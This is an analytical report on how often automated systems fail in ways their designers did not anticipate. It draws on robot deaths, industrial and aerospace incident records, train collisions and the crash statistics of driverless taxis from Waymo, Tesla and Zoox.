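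In September 2026 a packing robot at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man in his forties, who died four days later. *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (Seoul Shinmun [서울신문], 2026) reports that he and a colleague had gone underneath the robot to check it after it stopped. Police believe that the colleague came out first, thought the man had come out too and restarted it. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (Seol, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the robot was restarted after staff told everyone to leave but failed to notice that the man was still inside, tidying goods on a pallet.

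### Why most robot deaths were not unanticipated

The hazard behind deaths of this kind is one of the oldest in robotics, though the deaths shock the people involved. In 1984 a worker in the United States entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. NIOSH published a warning that December. OSHA's *Robotics* still lists the warning, along with a summary of a case in which a robot pinned a maintenance worker against a steel safety pole. Layne's census begins in 1992, so all 41 deaths in it occurred at least seven years after the warning.

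At least 24 of the 41 cases happened during maintenance. In 32 cases the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power, and it appears that the robot was usually doing what its program required. Designers put robots in cages because they know that a moving arm can crush someone. They also require workers to shut off the power and lock the switch before going in, a procedure known as lockout. In the strict sense, then, this hazard was anticipated.

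Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone went into a dangerous place. They also examined three risk assessments from electronics manufacturers, which listed 27, 10 and 33 hazards. None considered the reasons a worker might enter a dangerous place, such as haste, fatigue or a tight deadline. These assessments did not cover the robots in the accidents, so they do not show that this omission caused any particular injury.

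The objection has some force, because people enter cells for predictable reasons. Layne's data describe the task for 17 of the maintenance deaths, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. If a robot jams several times a shift and lockout takes longer than clearing the jam, some workers will skip lockout. A designer who assumes nobody will skip it makes the same sort of mistake Boeing made about pilots' reactions. Designers anticipated the hazard but underestimated how often people would meet it. That puts some of these deaths in the third grade, conceived but dismissed, though only the original hazard analyses could show how many.

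A smaller group of accidents involves equipment that misled people or failed. Operations Engineer, a trade magazine, describes an engineer who climbed into a machine that he thought had stopped but was only pausing in its automatic cycle. Another engineer entered through an interlocked gate, and the machine restarted because the interlock had failed. In the Korean data, Lee and colleagues list 35 cases under "maloperation", which covers workers' errors and robot malfunctions, and 26 under faulty correction and breakdown. These 61 cases make up 17% of the accidents. Even a broken interlock is a standard entry in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

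### Buncefield and "atypical" accidents

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, is a better candidate for an unanticipated failure. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two British regulators responsible for major industrial hazards), reconstructs the night of 10–11 December 2005. The French accident database ARIA adds details of the vapour cloud.

1. At 18:50 a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres.
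2. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck. The screen showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms depended on the same gauge, so none of them sounded, and the supervisors were in the habit of relying on alarms.
3. By 05:37 the tank was overflowing through vents in its roof. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves automatically and sounded a final alarm, but it did not work.
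4. Cameras recorded a white cloud about a metre deep at 05:38 and two metres deep at 05:46. There was no wind to disperse it, and it spread until it was some 360 metres across and had drifted beyond the site.
5. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by the time of the explosion. The blast injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

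The overflow itself was no great surprise, because the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff or contractors had freed it each time without finding the cause. That resembles the fourth grade, a known failure wrongly believed fixed, although one supervisor distrusted the gauge enough to ask for a backup switch. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off. A review of the new switch when it replaced the old one in 2004 could have caught the problem, so this failure was foreseeable but not looked for.

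*The Buncefield Explosion* (2011), a conference paper, states that common hazard assessments would have predicted a blast pressure of 5 kilopascals, but that the actual pressure was 200. ARIA gives 70 to 100 kilopascals near the point of ignition, which is still far above the predicted level. FABIG, an industry group concerned with fire and explosions, reports that people had not previously considered such depots a significant explosion risk. Later research showed that trees and bushes can speed up a flame as it passes through a cloud, enough in some conditions to cause a detonation.

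Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues call Buncefield an "atypical" accident, one that common risk assessment methods do not treat as credible because it departs from normal expectations. *Development of Advanced Tools and Methods for the Assessment and Management* (Paltrinieri, 2012) presents such scenarios as a limit of current hazard identification. The term covers both explosions that nobody had imagined and explosions that experts elsewhere knew about, so it does not show which grade Buncefield belongs in.

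The Competent Authority considered the severity of the Buncefield explosion far greater than anyone could reasonably have anticipated. But the Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group noted that the official investigation had listed seven earlier incidents of "some similarity", and HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* later found that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in little or no wind. Similarities are easier to see in hindsight, but seven cases are enough to suggest that a large explosion was foreseeable. The mechanism was much less foreseeable, since the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board still could not explain the explosion's violence when it published its initial report.

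Working overfill protection would have prevented the explosion whether or not anyone understood how such an explosion could happen, so the Competent Authority could say that there was nothing new to learn from the accident about prevention. But companies decide how reliable a safeguard must be, and how close to build offices, partly from the damage they expect if the safeguard fails. If their analysis leaves out the worst consequence, weak protection can look adequate.

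### Exposure, near misses and small firms

None of these sources records hours of exposure. A law firm's article, Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, cites a 2021 industry estimate of over 310,000 industrial robots in US factories. Layne counted nine deaths from 2013 to 2017, or 1.8 a year. Dividing by the 2021 estimate gives roughly six deaths per million robots per year. The true rate was probably higher, because there were fewer robots from 2013 to 2017. The calculation also doesn't account for how much each robot runs, and it includes all deaths, not only those from unanticipated failures.

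Robot-hours would not be the ideal measure either, because the danger is concentrated in the short periods when someone is inside the cell. A robot might run for 6,000 hours a year, with a person in its cell for 20 of them. If 59% of deaths happen in those 20 hours, as the share of maintenance deaths would suggest, each of them is about 400 times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. The hours are invented, but the example shows how a fleet's accident rate could double with no change in the robots, because they jammed more often.

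National accident databases also omit near misses. The gauge on Tank 912 at Buncefield stuck about once a week for three months, but such a database would have contained nothing about the tank before the explosion. The depot's own defect log did not record how often the gauge stuck, so the operations manager did not know.

Few of the recorded incidents occurred at small firms. In Layne's data, 29 of the 41 deaths occurred at employers with more than 100 workers and six at those with 50 to 100. The other six were in other or unknown categories. Workplaces with fewer than 50 full-time workers account for about 12% of the Ohio claims. The reason may only be that small firms had few robots, which were expensive to install. Layne expects them to have more as prices fall. A small workshop is also less likely to have a safety engineer who can analyse the risks.

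These records can help only with the first of the three frequency questions, the share of accidents that designers failed to anticipate, and they support a judgment rather than a percentage. Most of the robot deaths involved a familiar hazard, and HSE thought most of its control-system failures were foreseeable. The records cannot give a rate of unanticipated accidents because they lack exposure data and a reliable count of which accidents were unanticipated. They also cannot show how fast new failure modes appear, because a description such as "caught in running equipment" can cover both a long-known fault and a new one.

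## Incident records from aircraft, spacecraft and trains

Aerospace accident investigators can often compare what a machine did with the program it was running, which factory inspectors can rarely do. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, eight more than the August 2023 edition of the same NASA dataset.

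### Fifty-five software incidents

Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books, journals and websites they could verify. They included an incident if the software behaved unexpectedly, programmers could in hindsight have written it differently, and the result was a death, a lost mission, lost time or money, or a close call. They then asked the same questions about every incident.

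| The team's judgement | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| The software produced wrong output instead of stopping | 47 | 85% |
| Extra code could have averted the incident | 22 | 40% |
| Traditional programming error | 10 | 18% |
| "Unknown-unknown" | 9 | 16% |
| A reboot would have cleared the problem | 4 | 7% |

The 85% figure matters because a simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped responding and restart it, but can't detect that a computer is steering the wrong way. The figure probably overstates the share of software failures that produce wrong output, because a freeze that a timer fixes in time causes no loss and never reaches a list of notable incidents.

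The 40% covers cases where the team judged that adding some code could have averted the problem. These include missing requirements and situations nobody had planned for, however obvious they look now. The 16% covers cases where the team judged that people on the project could not reasonably have known about the problem within its budget and schedule. All nine of these unknown unknowns are among the 22 cases of absent code. In the other 13, the team thought people on the project could have known.

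The team judged both answers in hindsight, and some of its judgements are open to challenge. Prokop counts the 737 MAX as an unknown unknown, although Boeing had assessed the failure and one of its engineers had asked about it. Gemini 3, a crewed capsule that landed short in 1965, is also doubtful. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) attributed the short landing to planning software that left out the Earth's rotation, which sounds like an ordinary mistake. Prokop later classed it as an unknown unknown, on the grounds that the capsule had produced less lift than wind-tunnel tests predicted. Without these two cases, the share of unknown unknowns falls from 16% to 13%.

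The figure fell from 20% in the August 2023 edition because the team added eight incidents that it thought knowable. The same nine incidents appear in both editions, so the drop does not mean that engineers had become better at foreseeing trouble.

The overall 16% depends even more heavily on how many spacecraft incidents the teams happened to find. Of the nine unknown unknowns, five involved aircraft, three involved launch vehicles and one (Gemini 3) involved a spacecraft. The dataset contains 31 spacecraft incidents but only eight aircraft incidents, so the share is about 3% for spacecraft and over 60% for aircraft. Eight cases are far too few to show that aircraft software is less predictable.

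Neither percentage measures the share of failures that the designers had not anticipated. An unexpected value, a number too large for the space allotted to it, shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance computers. The NASA team answered "no" to both questions because the fault was in existing code and the project could have found it, but the designers had not anticipated it. The dataset must contain more such cases, so the unanticipated share is probably well above 40%, but nobody can calculate it without the original hazard analyses. Prokop leaves why programmers wrote the software as they did to further study.

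The dataset has no exposure figures, so one cannot calculate a rate from it either. Public records also omit some failures. The 2022 round of the project examined 42 incidents, but 18 were proprietary aerospace cases, and Prokop presented results only for the other 24.

### Mars Polar Lander

The loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 is one of the 13 cases in which code was missing but the project could have known. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so investigators reconstructed the probable sequence of events from ground tests. John Casani chaired the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA. His *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000) describes the sequence as follows.

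1. The lander unfolded its three legs while it was still hanging from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the movement of unfolding could produce a brief false signal.
2. The software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. In tests, most of the false signals lasted long enough, so at least one of the three legs had almost certainly produced one.
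3. The software was supposed to ignore any signal that arrived before the final part of the descent. Because of a programming error, it kept the false touchdown in memory.
4. At an altitude of 40 metres the software began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored one and shut down the engines.
5. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. Without thrust, it would have hit the ground at roughly nine times its intended landing speed.

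Several safeguards could have prevented this failure. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* notes that the sensor had no electrical filtering to remove short disturbances. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans required checking that the lander could tolerate such signals. SpaceRef reports that a test before launch failed to expose the flaw because technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly.

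Late in the mission, JPL had one more chance to catch the problem. After losing another Mars spacecraft that September, it asked more than 50 senior engineers to build a fault tree for the landing, and they listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The engineers were satisfied after the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software.

That puts the probable cause in the fourth grade of surprise, known and wrongly believed fixed. The hazard analysis had listed the hazard, but the engineers accepted a description of the software instead of testing the safeguard with a false signal. Casani's board also considered six other explanations plausible, including an unsurvivable landing site and a collision with the parachute, and could not rule them out without flight data.

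### The F-22s at the date line

On 10 February 2007, twelve F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment. (The Air Force's notice, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), gives 11 February, the date at the destination.) According to Time, the satellite navigation and communications links began to fail about a third of the way through the flight. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* reports that six aircraft were affected.

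The aircraft had reached the 180th meridian, which the International Date Line follows for much of its length. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that one pilot contacted Lockheed Martin for help during the flight, and that several others tried to reboot their systems without success. The squadron followed its refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, and the clear weather allowed the pilots to keep the tankers in sight. Engineers identified the fault within hours and corrected it within days, and ten of the aircraft reached Okinawa the following weekend.

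The Air Force never published the exact mechanism. Time attributed the failure to a lack of code for crossing the date line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the problem was longitude, not the date. Going west, longitude rises to 180 degrees west and then continues from 180 degrees east. An aircraft that moves from 179.99 degrees west to 179.99 degrees east travels about two kilometres at Hawaii's latitude, but a program that simply subtracts one longitude from the other will calculate that it has gone almost all the way round the world. Either explanation fits what the pilots saw. The widely repeated story that the fuel systems also crashed came from a retired general on television. The Air Force officials cited by Time described problems with satellite navigation and communications.

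The failure belongs in the second grade, foreseeable but not looked for, because the date line is well known and the aircraft was meant to cross the Pacific. Prokop uses this case to question whether better requirements are the answer. Someone could have written a requirement that calculations allow for the date line, but only after noticing the problem. A simulated flight to Japan would have revealed it even if no one had thought of it.

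The case also shows a weakness in measuring exposure in hours. An F-22 could fly over the United States for years without crossing the 180th meridian, where the failure occurred. Those trouble-free hours would count towards its safety record, but they wouldn't show whether it could cross the meridian safely.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Under civil aviation's best-known safety target, manufacturers must show that no "failure condition" that could prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely is expected more than about once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and may have several possible causes.

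According to European guidance on the rule, the number came from past experience, which suggested a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of accidents due to failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

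The target therefore applies to conditions that analysts have listed and rated as catastrophic. They make no calculation for a failure they never list, and a failure they underrate gets a less strict target, as happened when Boeing rated unintended activation of the 737 MAX's trim software as only "major".

Engineers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours before it enters service. Even a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years. Engineers instead calculate such low failure rates by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent channels. If two independent channels each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

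Software undermines the assumption that failures are independent. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Aviation regulators rely on the disciplined development process set out in DO-178C, the industry's guide to airborne software, rather than asking for a probability of software failure.

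In October 2008, one of three sensor units on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent spikes of false data to the flight computers without marking them as invalid. The computers pitched the nose down, seriously injuring 12 people. Prokop notes that the designers had never considered such spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) found that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340.

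One event in 28 million hours is about 36 times the target rate of one in a billion hours. But the aircraft landed and nobody died, so the fairer comparison may be the weaker target for "hazardous" conditions, one in 10 million hours, which the design met. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. The estimate is also biased upward, since investigators calculated it only because the failure had happened. Aircraft may have many other overlooked conditions that they have never encountered, and including those would lower the average rate.

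So the case shows that a condition outside the analysis can occur in service at a rate the analysis did not predict, but it does not show that the predictions are wrong by any particular factor. Prokop gives a more severe example, the loss of NASA's experimental X-43A aircraft and its booster rocket in 2001. Investigators blamed analytical models that had overestimated the margin of safety.

### Two train collisions

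Railways automated their signalling before aircraft had computers, and they depend on fail-safe design, in which any fault should stop the trains. The classic example is the track circuit, which sends an electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels short-circuit the rails, the receiver loses the signal, and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect, so the most likely fault causes a delay rather than a collision.

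On 22 June 2009 a track circuit on the Washington Metro failed to detect a stopped train. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2010) found that the circuit's electronics had generated a spurious signal, which reached the receiver without passing through the rails. The receiver therefore indicated an empty track whether or not a train was there. The fault followed the replacement of a trackside component five days earlier. Most trains had enough speed to roll through the section, but one moving slowly under manual control stopped inside it, undetected. The automatic controls signalled the next train to proceed. Its operator applied the emergency brake too late, and the collision killed her and eight other people.

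In 2005 a track circuit near Rosslyn station had failed to detect trains in a similar way, and the train operators braked to avoid a collision. Metro's engineers then devised a better test for track circuits. The Safety Board concluded that this test would have exposed the faulty circuit in 2009, but Metro had not made it routine across the network. The 2009 crash is closest to the fourth grade, because Metro had dealt with the circuit at Rosslyn but had not made sure that the same hazard could not appear elsewhere. The designers of the electronics may never have considered the spurious signal. If so, the crash would get a different grade if one judged them instead of Metro.

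In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two trains with no passengers aboard collided at a crossover near Hong Kong's Central station while the rail operator was testing a new signalling system for the Tsuen Wan line. Three computers could control the trains there: a main one, a backup that ran alongside it, and a third in case both failed. The third received only part of the others' data, so that a fault in them would be less likely to spread to it, and had to recreate the rest itself.

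The test simulated the failure of the first two computers. According to Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (2019), an error the contractor made while reworking the software prevented the third computer from recreating the data that marked the crossover as a place where two trains could conflict, so it let both trains proceed. The third computer was meant to protect against a common-cause failure, but it created a hazard that a system with two computers would not have had. The department also criticised the contractor's risk assessment and its simulations, which had not adequately covered the switch to the third computer, so the failure was foreseeable but the contractor had not looked for it.

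Neither collision gives an accident rate for driverless metros. All four trains had an operator in the cab, and a crash investigation does not count the train-kilometres travelled without a crash. The Hong Kong collision would also be excluded from such a rate because it happened before the system entered service. Even a well-measured rate for driverless lines would partly reflect their fenced tracks and platform doors, which prevent many of the situations that cars face on streets.

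### Four shares that do not average

The factory and aerospace records now provide four percentages that someone might take for the share of failures that designers did not anticipate.

| Source | Cases and how they were selected | What the percentage counts | Share | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 control-system failures, published to raise awareness | Primary cause lay in the specification | 44% | The regulator |
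| Lee and colleagues | 369 South Korean robot accidents that injured operators | Maloperation, faulty correction or breakdown | 17% | Researchers using official records |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, chosen because software misbehaved | Extra code could have averted the incident | 40% | NASA teams |
| Prokop | The same 55 incidents | The project could not reasonably have known | 16% | NASA teams |

The percentages measure different things. HSE asked when the mistake entered the project, Lee and colleagues sorted accidents by immediate cause, and the NASA teams asked about a remedy and then about what people could have known. The F-22 failure, for example, would count towards the 40% but not the 16%, and HSE would probably have blamed the specification if it had examined the failure.

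Their average would also depend on the method used. The simple average of one percentage from each source (44%, 17% and 40%) is 34%. Pooling the cases (15, 61 and 22 out of a combined 458) gives 21%, only because the Korean records contain far more accidents than the other two sources combined. Using both NASA figures would count nine incidents twice.

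## How often driverless cars crash

Driverless taxis are the best source of figures on how much an autonomous system is used, which most factory, aerospace and rail records lack. The US government collects reports of their crashes, and one operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Together these give a crash rate per mile, which includes all crashes, whether or not the designers had anticipated the cause.

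### The US reporting rule

Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required the makers and operators it names, but not private owners, to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under a rule called the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, distinguishes two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, usually within set operating limits. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. NHTSA publishes a separate file of crashes for each kind, based on the system in use, so the same model of car can appear in both.

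A crash qualifies if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Companies must report a qualifying crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly and don't have to report less serious Level 2 crashes.

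The 2025 amendment added a $1,000 damage threshold for the monthly reports. A company must still report a crash below this threshold if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. A minor crash in which a van hits a robotaxi stopped at a red light may therefore go unreported. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies. Both changes lower the counts, so a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 does not by itself show safer driving.

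Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written narrative. Anyone trying to judge whether the designers had anticipated a failure would want all three. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a Waymo report in which the day and street names are blank, but the narrative still describes how another car hit a cyclist during a U-turn and the bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. Tesla, by contrast, withheld the whole narrative for four crashes in September 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which AutoGuide's staff wrote using AI and then edited.

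The larger gap in the data is mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* confirms that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Without those figures, raw crash counts can be very misleading. By late 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the reports, and most of its cars were privately owned ones with driver assistance. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* cites the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who says that Tesla has more such cars on the road than its rivals and collects more crash data from them. A manufacturer whose cars send back no data may never learn that its driver-assistance system was on during a crash.

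### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The following counts come from calculations using Waymo's published differences and percentages.

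| Crashes in which | Expected with human drivers | Observed with Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The "expected" column depends on several choices. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and dividing crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

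Waymo's last adjustment is for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so those two comparisons probably favour human drivers slightly.

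The counts for both Waymo and human drivers include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The reduction is largest where a driver's own decisions matter most. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404. In front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver runs into the back of a Waymo, it had 88, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

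### Independent work

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, analyzed the federal reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. They then kept only the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

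The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes an ordinary driver would report. If they had kept 96 of Waymo's driverless crashes instead of 64, the reduction would have been 52%. Many people do not report crashes that they should, which biases the comparison in the other direction. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

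Matthew Raifman and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, maintain a dashboard of the crashes reported in California. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) uses it to show that Waymo's crashes in the state rose from 304 in 2024 to more than 590 in 2025. But Waymo's reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The looser reporting rule must explain some of that tenfold drop, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 crashes that Waymo had reported so far in 2026 happened while its car was stopped.

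### Objections and replies

Critics quoted by Quartz want more evaluations that do not come from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a better answer because it used its own rules for what to count, but it still relied on crash reports that Waymo had filed and mileage that Waymo had volunteered. An error in the mileage would affect both Waymo's results and those of the IIHS study, and outsiders have no independent mileage record to check.

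Critics also object that the cars drive only on mapped city roads in mild weather. Waymo answers that its benchmark comes from the same places, so the human drivers had no snow either. That makes the comparison fair for mild weather in Phoenix, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. Even within its cities, Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

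The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is a reasonable aim, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober friend needs a comparison with sober drivers. The closest to a stricter test is a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars of model years 2018 to 2021, only slightly below the 92% reduction compared with cars of all ages. The comparison with newer cars still includes drunk drivers.

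The claimed 95% reduction is imprecise because it is based on only three serious crashes. By the usual statistical method for rare events, a fleet that records three could have a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Compared with the 58 expected, that means a true reduction of between about 85% and 99%, so even at the low end such crashes are much rarer.

A harder problem is that Waymo pools every mile since the service began, across many versions of its software, because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. The pooled crash rate may therefore differ from that of the current version, and a fault introduced in last month's update would barely change the average.

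### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, most of them with monitors, or 17.5 crashes per million miles, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026). The headline's comparison is unsound because Tesla had to report bumps at walking pace, which few human drivers would report. Waymo is a better comparison. It had 1,267 reported crashes and about 125 million driverless miles by autumn 2025, according to TechSpot, or about 10 crashes per million miles. But 14 crashes is a small sample, so Tesla's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 29 per million. Nobody outside the company knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

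Tesla has since removed the monitors from most of its cars. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the company's safety report on 3.1 million miles driven without an employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Over the same distance, it would expect human drivers to cause 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist.

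The zero for injuries covers only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla left out a crash that Waymo would have counted, in which one vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is very weak evidence, since drivers who average 0.52 such crashes over a given distance will have none 59% of the time. The record is also very new. Tesla had only just passed a million driverless miles on 3 September (Teslarati, *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, 2026), so about two-thirds of the total came from the following six weeks. Later corrections may change the record. Tesla first reported a crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then added in December that someone had gone to hospital.

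| Company and period | Reported crashes | Matching mileage | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to autumn 2025 | 1,267 | About 125 million | 10 |
| Tesla, June 2025 to February 2026, mostly with monitors | 14 | About 800,000 | 17.5 |
| Tesla, all reports in the driverless file by autumn 2026 | 43 | Not published | Unknown |
| Zoox, California, 2026 | 18 | Not published | Unknown |

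Dividing Tesla's 43 crash reports, which come from AutoGuide, by its 3.1 million miles would not give a valid crash rate, because the reports include cars with monitors and the mileage excludes them. For Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the Los Angeles Times found 18 crashes in California in 2026, and IIHS found 10 between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for a police report. Without mileage, these counts can't show whether Zoox is safer or more dangerous than Waymo.

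### Fatal crashes

According to the Los Angeles Times, three fatal crashes have involved a Waymo with no safety driver, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In January 2025 a collision in San Francisco involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person. Later that year a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died.

Police and Waymo gave different accounts of the third, in Dallas in August 2026. In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police said that a man entered the road, an SUV hit him, and he fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo said that its car had already detected him and slowed to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear. The police investigation was still open at the time.

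The first two crashes are probably among the three in the last row of Waymo's table, because its city rates imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. In Los Angeles, where Waymo had no serious crashes in 67 million miles up to June, a car hit a pedestrian in July, then crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that the pedestrian was seriously injured. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence, so this one will probably be added to the row as the city's first, although the robotaxi seems to have had no part in causing the injury.

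Legal fault is a poor guide to whether a driverless car failed, because a car can be blameless in a collision and still have missed a chance to avoid it that an alert driver would have taken. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and reported that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, but 82% when it replaced the other driver. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the three real deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers.

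### Low crash rates and new failure modes

Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle the difficult situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. The argument is good for common situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but weak for rare ones, because they have little effect on the total crash rate.

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a fleet's software contains 200 undiscovered failure modes, each of which causes a dangerous event once in a billion miles on average, and that one event in ten injures somebody. Together they would cause 0.02 injury crashes per million miles, 3% of Waymo's present rate of 0.67. Yet about 19 of the failure modes would appear in the fleet's first 100 million miles. After 271 million miles, about 15 new ones would appear in the next 100 million, even if engineers had permanently fixed every earlier one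 when it first appeared. At four million miles a week, a new failure mode would appear about every 12 days, although the fleet would remain far safer than human drivers.

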